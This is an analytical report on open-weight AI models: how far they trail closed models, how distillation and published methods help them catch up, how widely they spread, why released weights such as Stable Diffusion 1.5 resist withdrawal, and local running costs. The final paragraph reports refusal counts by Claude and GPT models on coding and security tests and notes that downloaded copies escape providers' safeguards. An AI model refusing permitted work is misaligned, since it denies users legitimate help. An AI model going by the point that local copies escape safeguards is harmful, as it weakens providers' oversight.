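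scaling01 had forecast in July that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after its April launch. November would be about seven months, so Moonshot may have been somewhat quicker than expected, although the forecast used the ECI and Raschka used a different index. The forecast also shows why the usual figure can sound too reassuring. Kimi K3's lag of about five months described how long ago closed models had been at its level. It did not mean that open models would reach the current frontier in five months.

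Unreleased models would also make it harder to tell when a plateau began. If research stalled at the leading companies, they would still have finished models to test and release, so the public frontier could keep rising for several months. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. With a similar delay, open developers who are six months behind the public frontier would need about ten months from the day research stalled to catch up.

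### How followers catch up

The developers of the best open models have much less computing power than the companies they follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lag of a few months is surprisingly short for such a large difference in resources.

Published methods help explain how open-weight models keep up with the frontier. Most of China's leading laboratories have published details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) describes how these laboratories build on one another's work, which leaves each with less to discover for itself.

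Secret methods also spread, because once a product succeeds, other developers know that the approach works. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. In another example, from Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with limited public information.

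Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, but this doesn't clearly favour the labs that are behind. People move in both directions, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used nearly twice as much compute to train Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which scored four ECI points higher than the Llama model and took about an eleventh of the compute to train. Training materials also become cheaper. According to Lambert, the leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new reinforcement-learning environments, and the followers buy them later at a steep discount.

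Copying still takes time and money. Epoch AI points out that even a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to work out what succeeds despite having access to published research. These delays make it hard to close the gap completely while the frontier keeps moving, but if it stopped, open-weight developers would still catch up, only later.

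### What distillation contributes

Distillation is the most disputed of the followers' methods. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, the smaller or weaker "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of the "teacher". For each token, training reduces

loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the capital of Australia, the student learns both numbers, including which wrong answer is the more plausible.

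Closed services don't normally reveal the full set of probabilities, so outsiders send large numbers of prompts, collect the answers and train the student to predict that text. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) treats this as a second variety of the same technique. The formula still applies, with p set to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, so the loss is −log q for that token. The loss is 0.69 if the student gives that token a 50% chance and 0.11 if it gives it 90%.

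Chinese developers have almost certainly used the output of American models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI has told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees found ways around its access restrictions. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

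How much the student models gained is less certain. Anthropic says these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It has detailed evidence of the traffic, but it cannot see how the laboratories used the answers. It also competes with them and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

Interconnects AI's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to make much difference to a large model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is substantial, since the comparable training set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But a large collection of answers doesn't necessarily produce a better model, and researchers have often found that training on a particular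 teacher model's answers makes the student model worse.

Distillation is most useful at the start of post-training, when a developer wants to introduce a new skill. The reinforcement learning that follows depends on the model's own attempts at each task, so another model's answers cannot replace them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Fable 5 came out too late to influence Kimi K3 much.

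*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that Chinese progress would not slow greatly if American companies cut off access to their models. DeepSeek has already trained a reasoning model from a base model using only reinforcement learning, with no examples of another model's reasoning. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. American laboratories pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same. In this view, they use Claude mainly because it is cheaper than hiring people. The writer works at Zyphra, an AI developer that itself trains on other models' outputs, and so has direct experience of the practice but also an interest in it.

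Epoch AI thinks distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, may cut the compute needed to approach the frontier severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It describes the evidence as weak. The benefit also depends on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights distilled from it scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

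The evidence suggests that distillation speeds up the progress of open-weight models but is not the main source of their abilities. It could continue during a plateau, because new models could still learn from the best open models, and from closed ones as long as their developers keep selling access. But distillation would help less as student models got closer to their teachers, because they would have less left to learn.

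### From a lag to a gap

Open-weight models can seem closer to the frontier when the gap is measured in months than when it is measured in benchmark points. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the best closed model was already at 60.

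A simple formula connects the two. If open models are always where closed models were L months ago, and the closed frontier gains g points a month, then

gap = g × L

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of the formula. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in April 2026, a gain of about 1.1 points a month. Multiplying that rate by the stricter lag of six months gives a gap of 6.6 points. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points, with a confidence interval of 7 to 11.

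The four-month lag would give a gap of only 4.4 points, partly because it counts open models as level when they are still slightly behind. Most of the remaining difference is probably because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose an open model scores 151.6 and the first closed model to pass it scores 153.5. The lag starts from zero that day, but the gap is already almost two points.

If the lag stayed at six months but the frontier's progress halved to 0.55 points a month, the gap would also halve, to 3.3 points. If the frontier stopped improving, the gap would close after six months.

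These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that followers keep their pace, repeating the frontier's last six months of progress in six months. Recent growth supports this. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Zhipu 16.2. At those rates, closing even the measured eight-point gap would take only six to seven months. If the frontier only slowed and followers kept that pace, they would eventually overtake it, but they would have to stop depending on the leaders' discoveries.

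The second assumption is that followers can make progress without a stronger model to learn from. Suppose instead that their progress depends entirely on how far ahead the leaders are, and that each month they gain an amount equal to one sixth of the current gap. With the frontier moving at 1.1 points a month, this produces the same steady gap of 6.6 points as before, so present-day measurements cannot tell the two cases apart. They differ only once the frontier stops:

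| Months after the change | Frontier slows by half, fixed lag | Frontier stops, fixed lag | Frontier stops, progress depends on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 3.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Even in the last column, the followers close almost two thirds of the gap within six months, and after a year the difference is less than one point, too small to measure reliably with the ECI. Heavy dependence on distillation would therefore slow the last part of the catch-up but not prevent most of it. The reality is probably between the two, since reinforcement learning lets followers improve without a stronger teacher.

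Of the ways in which followers keep up, Epoch AI thinks only their own innovation could take them past the old frontier, and it sees no reason to expect them to innovate faster than richer competitors. If the leaders stopped because nobody could find a better method, the followers would most likely stop at about the same place.

### The GPT-4 years

Something like a plateau has happened once already. For a year and a half after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the public frontier rose little above it. In Epoch AI's scores, GPT-4 had about 126 points and the best closed model in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 130. That is a gain of about 0.27 points a month, roughly a quarter of the recent rate.

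Open models had started far behind. In July 2023 the best of them, Meta's Llama-2-70B, scored 39.9 on the combined tests that Cloutier and colleagues use for this era, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was itself weaker than GPT-4. A year later Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 ECI points, so close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch AI rated the two as equal. The gap nearly disappeared when the frontier slowed, as the formula's main prediction said it would.

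The first open model that Epoch AI counts as level with GPT-4 came out 14 months after it, and Llama 3.1-405B came out 16 months after it. Open developers now have more money and experience than they did in 2023, and they are starting much closer to the frontier, so those figures are better seen as a cautious estimate of how long catching up would take than as a forecast.

The gap widened again within weeks. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. On the ECI, o1-mini was almost nine points ahead of Llama 3.1-405B, compared with a gap of two points in July. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but by then OpenAI's reasoning models had been out for three months and GPT-4o was no longer at the frontier.

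Cloutier and colleagues attribute the flat period mostly to OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster while it developed reasoning models. The episode is therefore good evidence that open models can catch up when the public frontier stands still, but much weaker evidence about what would happen at a real limit, which would also hold back the leaders' unreleased work. It also suggests that open models catching up would be a poor sign that AI had reached such a limit, because they also caught up in 2024, just before a major advance.

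### If the followers stall first

Open-weight developers may stall before the frontier labs do. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips, China's immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a slowdown there would affect users everywhere.

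Chinese developers depend on the United States in several ways. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide these developers' capabilities into a domestic part, from Chinese compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The US-derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, the use of American models in research, and knowledge brought home by returning researchers or obtained through espionage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek as still extremely dependent on American technology. It reports that V4 can run on Huawei chips, but that US officials say DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips.

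Losing some of these inputs would slow the followers, even if it didn't stop them. If their progress halved while the frontier kept gaining 1.1 points a month, the gap would grow from 6.6 points to 13.2 in a year. If the frontier then stopped, the followers would need two years to reach it at half speed, compared with six months if they had kept their original pace. If the followers had instead stopped completely, the gap after that year would be 19.8 points, or 18 months of frontier progress, and it would stay that size if the frontier then stopped too.

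Whether open-weight models would catch up therefore depends on why the frontier stopped. A limit to current methods would hold back only the developers who had reached it, and the rest could keep improving up to that point. A worldwide shortage of chips or money could stop leaders and followers at the same time, leaving the gap between them in place.

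## How widely have released models spread, and can they be withdrawn?

If every developer stopped releasing models at once, users would have only those already published. Those models are very widely used, although nobody knows exactly how widely, and the popular ones are almost impossible to withdraw. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, whose website is the main place for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face (2026), the site had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025.

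### Whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work for the company and could use its internal logs. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, because many of those have no users besides their makers. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the site, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

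Download counts for old models needed a further correction, because some software fetches these models automatically without really using them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M during routine testing. For their rankings, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

| Origin of the model | Share of downloads since June 2020 | Share among models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
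|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Their share began to fall when thousands of hobbyists started adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and was marginal by 2025. In the final year, the most downloaded account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. The most downloaded single model, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8%.

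*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a narrower set of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and the small models that sort and search text. By March 2026 these had 2.04 billion downloads. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of them (56%), American models 723 million (35%) and European models 163 million (8%). A year earlier American models had led, with 177 million downloads to 97 million for Chinese models. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

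Some of that growth may be noise. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025 but added the later months unfiltered, and China took the lead almost exactly when the filtering stopped. Their figures for derivatives, which are models made by adapting existing ones, are less affected by this problem and show the same trend. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. The most popular base for derivatives has changed quickly. Mistral peaked at 57% of new derivatives in December 2023 and Meta at 44% in August 2024, and Qwen had reached 69% by February 2026.

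The two studies' figures for China, 17% and 56%, differ partly because Longpre and colleagues credit whoever uploads a model. When lmstudio-community publishes a compressed copy of a Qwen model, they credit lmstudio-community, which belongs to no country. Among downloads they could assign to a country, China's share was about 40%, close to the 41% that Hugging Face reported for the year to spring 2026. The figures also differ because Lambert and Brand leave out older search and classification models, many of which are American.

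Total downloads favour small models, which are cheaper to run and easier to build into other software. In February 2026 six small Qwen models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To allow for this, Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size:

relative adoption = D / C₁₀

Here D is the model's download count a given number of days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among models in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked it. China's lead in total downloads therefore doesn't mean that its models are the most downloaded in every size class.

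### What a download count measures

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a file, which by default is a short configuration file, not the weights. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every web request for that file counts, including requests that only ask for details about it. The public total also doesn't measure how many people downloaded the model. Developers have to buy detailed logs to count the different downloaders of their models, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

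Download counts are better for comparing models than for estimating how many people use them. Bots and testing scripts inflate the counts, while caching, or keeping a local copy for later use, lowers them. A cloud company can also download a model once and use that copy to serve millions of customers, none of whom appear in the counts.

Even comparisons of download counts need care. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for Qwen in the year so far, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) attributes the difference in Qwen's totals to downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. But it describes the 3 billion as a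 cumulative total, whereas Rai says it covers the past six months.

Hugging Face's figure works out to roughly 290 million Qwen downloads a month, which is hard to reconcile with the 154 million that Lambert and Brand recorded for February. Qwen downloads may have grown that fast, or Lambert and Brand's selection may leave out many Qwen models. Qwen ranks first in all the counts, but its actual number of downloads is uncertain by a factor of about two.

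Many model downloads have little to do with chatbots. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The most downloaded, with 9.1% of the downloads, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model had 406 million weights in 2025, not much more than the 326 million in 2023. The average rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period because a minority of users had begun to download very large models.

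### How much people use them

Hosting services record requests and tokens, which are closer to actual use. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, open and closed. In July 2026 its five most used models by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Mozilla found that eight of the top ten models in August had open weights, and that DeepSeek had replaced Google as the developer with the most requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks.

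OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however, because people who use only ChatGPT or Claude don't need a marketplace. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because it overrepresents models that are hard to reach any other way. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, by 龙, reports that open models handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building websites and applications. A November 2025 paper by Nagle and Yue, cited by Longpre and colleagues, put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. These estimates, which give open models between a fifth and a third, are probably closer to open models' overall share of usage than OpenRouter's top ten. Neither is likely to include much of what people run on their own machines.

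Surveys suggest that trying open models is more common than relying on them. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production, meaning a live product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Among the challenges developers named were computing costs (27%), security, privacy or legal compliance (26%), and poor performance (17%). Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the lower production rate does little to support its case.

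Downloads and use can also diverge over time. Llama models processed 37.4% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's ten leading open models in January 2025, but by August no Llama model was in the top ten. Yet the following March, Llama was second in total downloads, and developers still used it for about a tenth of new derivatives. Hugging Face reports that engagement with a new model lasts about six weeks on average. Users move on quickly because better models keep arriving, so they would have less reason to switch during a plateau.

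### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In Longpre and colleagues' sample of the most popular models, image generators made up 23% of downloads in 2025, slightly more than models that generate text. Several of the most downloaded image generators are old. One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is the best-documented example of a popular open-weight model that its developer withdrew.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), Runway created the model with funding from Stability AI and published it on Hugging Face in 2022. An early takedown request over a rights dispute did not remove it. Hugging Face flagged the page, reserved the right to disable it and waited for a formal legal request, according to the site's *Legal issue(s)* thread.

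Runway deleted the page itself at the end of August 2024. A Stanford researcher had called for the withdrawal of models trained on a dataset that had contained images of child abuse. Runway described the deletion as a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

By 7 September a volunteer had put the model back on Hugging Face, under an account named after it. The account's page has shown 2.36 million downloads for the main model, a figure that normally covers the past 30 days. Other users made their own copies. Hugging Face's *sd1.5backup* page holds a 15.2-gigabyte archive of Runway's files, and its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page describes another copy as an archival re-upload, although the person who posted it considered the model several generations out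 of date. Commercial hosts also need copies to run the model, and DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page offers it as an online service that doesn't depend on Runway's page.

After Runway's deletion, programs that fetched the model from the old address could no longer find it. A user who wanted to train a personal version, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help with the missing page. Another user replied with the address of the volunteer's copy.

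The copies became some of the most downloaded models on the site. Two re-uploads accounted for 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Their combined share was larger than that of the top-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. The ranking was supposed to exclude old models, but it counted this 2022 model as recent because the re-uploads had new creation dates. Runway's original page is missing from the data because Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected it. Some of these downloads are probably automatic, like those of other old models, but someone first had to point the software to the new address.

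Because released weights keep working without their developer, and a copy is as good as the original, a successful recall would have to reach every holder. Suppose that 1,000 people have a copy and that each of them, independently, deletes it with a probability of 99%:

chance that no copy survives = 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

On average ten copies would survive, and anyone with one of them could upload it again. But if only three people have a copy of an obscure model, the same calculation gives a 97% chance that none survives. More than half of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads when Longpre and colleagues collected their data, and many of these could disappear if their makers deleted them.

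### What can limit access

Licence restrictions on a model matter mostly to people who have something to lose. A company with customers and lawyers may stop using a model if the licence forbids its business, but nobody checks what runs on a home computer. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 page, as it appears in Juno360219's edit request *Delete* (2023), listed the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence. This licence allows people to share copies if they pass on its restrictions on harmful uses, so the volunteers who re-uploaded the model did not need Runway's permission.

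Most users have similar freedom. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, 55% of downloads in 2025 were covered by licences for open use, and another 10% came with an acceptable-use policy. The 31% with no documented licence leave a cautious company without clear permission to use the model. Developers can set stricter terms for future models. Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

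Hosting platforms can remove files even when the licence allows people to share them. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and add-ons for them, deleted at least 50,000 models, many of which imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had moved thousands of Civitai's models to Hugging Face, with the help of a program that transfers them in batches. The 5,000 models in the headline equal at most a tenth of those Civitai deleted, so the deletions may have made most of these models harder to find, although others may be on sites that nobody has searched.

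Dependence on a few websites is a more serious weakness. According to Hugging Face, 200 models account for about half of the site's downloads. If the site closed, or a government ordered it to remove a family of models, copies on people's disks would still work. Systems that fetch their models from the site each time they start would fail immediately, and new users would have to find another source they could trust. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 but decided against it, and TNW reports that Beijing has been weighing limits on foreign access to China's best models. Either measure would be much better at preventing new releases than at removing old ones.

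The largest models are harder for individuals to preserve. The backup of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a cheap memory stick, whereas Kimi K3 needs 5,600 gigabytes. Few people will keep a copy of a model they cannot run, so the survival of the largest models depends more on companies and research institutes, and there are probably enough of those to preserve them. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, also a very large model, had 11.7 million recorded downloads by May 2026. If only one in a thousand of those left a complete copy somewhere, there would be 11,700 copies.

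Derivatives also make released models harder to withdraw. In its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives added each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. The count depends heavily on the definition. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 for the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

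A compressed copy of a model, or a version with all its weights retrained, is a complete model and still works if the original disappears. An adapter is a small file that records only changes to an existing model, so it is useless without that model. People who own adapters therefore have a reason to preserve the original. This may help explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 has lasted so long, since hobbyists made thousands of adapters for the Stable Diffusion family.

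For language models, volunteers already do most of the copying. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them. If Alibaba deleted all its pages on Hugging Face, the other 28,477 conversions would still be available.

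## What does it cost to run a downloaded model?

Copies of a model are useful only to people who can afford to run them. For someone with a suitable graphics card, a million tokens of output from a mid-sized model costs roughly 30 cents in electricity. The price of the card can add more than ten times that if it sits idle most of the day, so renting is usually cheaper than owning.

### Memory

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory while the model runs. The space they need is

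memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantisation to 4 bits reduces this to half a byte, so a model with 27 billion weights needs 13.5 GB, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, needs 1,400 GB.

A "4-bit" file averages almost five bits per weight because it also contains scaling factors, and the people who make it usually keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, ran a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-weight model from Alibaba that took up 16.8 GB, compared with 55.6 GB for the original.

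Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights, according to its *Kimi K3* page, so the model needs no further compression. The download is much smaller than the 5.6 TB it would take at two bytes per weight. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explains that Moonshot left some parts, including the attention layers, at higher precision, so the download is larger than the 1.4 TB it would take if every weight were 4-bit. Holding the model in memory would take about 60 graphics cards with 24 GB each.

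A model also needs working memory for the text. It stores intermediate results for every token so far, to avoid computing them again for each new one:

memory per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, a model stores two sets of results, called keys and values. *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, by bowmanslayer, gives the figures for a newer Alibaba model. Sixteen of its 64 layers store keys and values, with 4 heads of 256 numbers for each set. At two bytes per number, that makes 65,536 bytes per token, or about 6.6 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens. The other 48 layers use a method that doesn't need this storage. If all 64 layers stored keys and values, the same text would take up 26 GB, more than the weights do at 4 bits.

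### Speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the weights from memory. With a single user, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. bowmanslayer's measurements show how well this works. They come from an Nvidia RTX 3090, an older gaming card with 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 936 GB a second.

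| Bits per weight | File size | Tokens per second | Size × speed | Longest text that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.1 GB | 32.3 | 714 GB/s | 32,512 tokens |
| 5 | 19.2 GB | 36.9 | 709 GB/s | 73,472 tokens |
| 4 | 16.5 GB | 41.4 | 685 GB/s | 111,872 tokens |
| 3 | 13.3 GB | 38.5 | 512 GB/s | 158,976 tokens |

Between 6 and 4 bits, the card reads at a nearly constant rate, about three quarters of its maximum, so the 4-bit file, which is 25% smaller than the 6-bit one, runs 28% faster. This pattern doesn't hold at 3 bits, probably because unpacking such heavily compressed weights takes extra computation. An 8-bit version doesn't fit on the card.

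This Alibaba model is "dense", meaning that every token uses all of the weights. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component chooses a few of them for each token. For each token, Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, plus some shared parts, so it reads 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, that is 52 GB per token instead of 1,400 GB. With a bandwidth of 1,000 GB a second, Kimi K3 would generate about 19 tokens a second, while a dense model of the same size would generate 0.7.

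The owner of a mixture-of-experts model still has to store all the experts, because the model may use any of them for the next token. These models therefore suit machines with a lot of moderately fast memory better than gaming cards, which have faster memory but much less of it. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory.

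Better software can produce more than one token per reading. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next token, and the main model checks the prediction while computing the token after it. This sped up bowmanslayer's card from 41 to 56 tokens a second. On an Apple M1 Max, the same technique made the model 11% slower, but switching to a program written for Apple's chips made it 42% faster.

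### What quantisation loses

A program can store a weight in 4 bits by rounding it to one of 16 levels. For example, if the weights in a block run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The rounding introduces small errors, but many of them cancel out.

The measured loss of accuracy from compression is small. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports that compressing the model to mostly 4-bit weights lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 83.49% to 82.92%. Scores fell most in science and mathematics, by 0.82 points, and least in social sciences, by 0.33 points.

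A multiple-choice test may miss losses that matter in longer tasks. If compression lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.8%, its chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake falls from 61% to 37%. The forum post includes no test of longer tasks.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a large model at 4 bits was a better choice than a smaller one at higher precision. Developers can also reduce the quality lost to rounding by training the model with it. Moonshot did this throughout Kimi K3's post-training, so the model learned to work with 4-bit weights. But compressing models much further would probably reduce quality, and bowmanslayer warns of a noticeable drop at 3 bits.

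### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a graphics card costs $2,000, draws 400 watts and writes 60 tokens a second, and that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. A million tokens take 16,667 seconds, or 4.63 hours:

electricity = 4.63 hours × 0.4 kW × $0.15 = $0.28

In three years of constant use, the card would write 5,676 million tokens:

hardware = $2,000 / 5,676 = $0.35 per million tokens

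At 10% use, the hardware would generate a tenth as many tokens as at full use, so its purchase price per token would be ten times as high.

| Cost per million tokens | Constant use | 10% use |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Card | $0.35 | $3.52 |
| Total | $0.63 | $3.80 |

Even 10% of the day is 2.4 hours of writing, more than most individuals need. The example also leaves out the rest of the computer and the power it uses when idle. The speed is realistic for a model with 27 billion weights, since bowmanslayer's older card came close to it.

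Each token costs much less to read in a prompt than to write in an answer. The model can process all the prompt's tokens together, so the weights are read once for hundreds of tokens. The RTX 3090 processed 1,183 prompt tokens a second, 29 times the rate at which it generated answer tokens.

### Renting or owning

A shared server does the same with different people's requests, reading the weights once to produce the next token for every user in the batch. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 requests together gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as handling them one at a time. That would cut the electricity cost in the example from 28 cents to between 1.4 and 2.5 cents. The gain is less than 64-fold partly because the server must still read each user's working memory separately.

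Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because different tokens use different experts. If the experts used by each token were independent, a batch of 64 requests to Kimi K3 would need about 68% of its 896 experts, and the amount of expert data read per token would fall by only 40% compared with a single request. With 1,000 requests, it would fall by 94%. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips), which only an operator with many customers could keep busy.

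Data-centre chips are also more energy-efficient even when they handle one request at a time. Tested this way on the same models, Nvidia's B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as Apple's M4 Max, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues.

Suppose a hosting company charges $1 per million tokens for the model in the example. Someone who bought the card would save 72 cents per million and have to run it non-stop for about 18 months to recover the $2,000. At a hosted price of 50 cents, that would take almost five years. Few buyers would save money this way, but someone who already owns the card for games or design work pays only for the electricity.

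People also run models locally for privacy and offline use. The user's text never leaves the machine, which may matter more to a hospital or a law firm than a small difference in price. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal.

People who run models locally also don't depend on a company's filters or its schedule for retiring models. In Moonshot AI's in-house coding tests, which include security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one of 80 tasks and gave a fallback response on 13, and 10 tasks triggered the cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Downloaded models also refuse some requests, but nobody can tighten the rules on a copy that someone already has.

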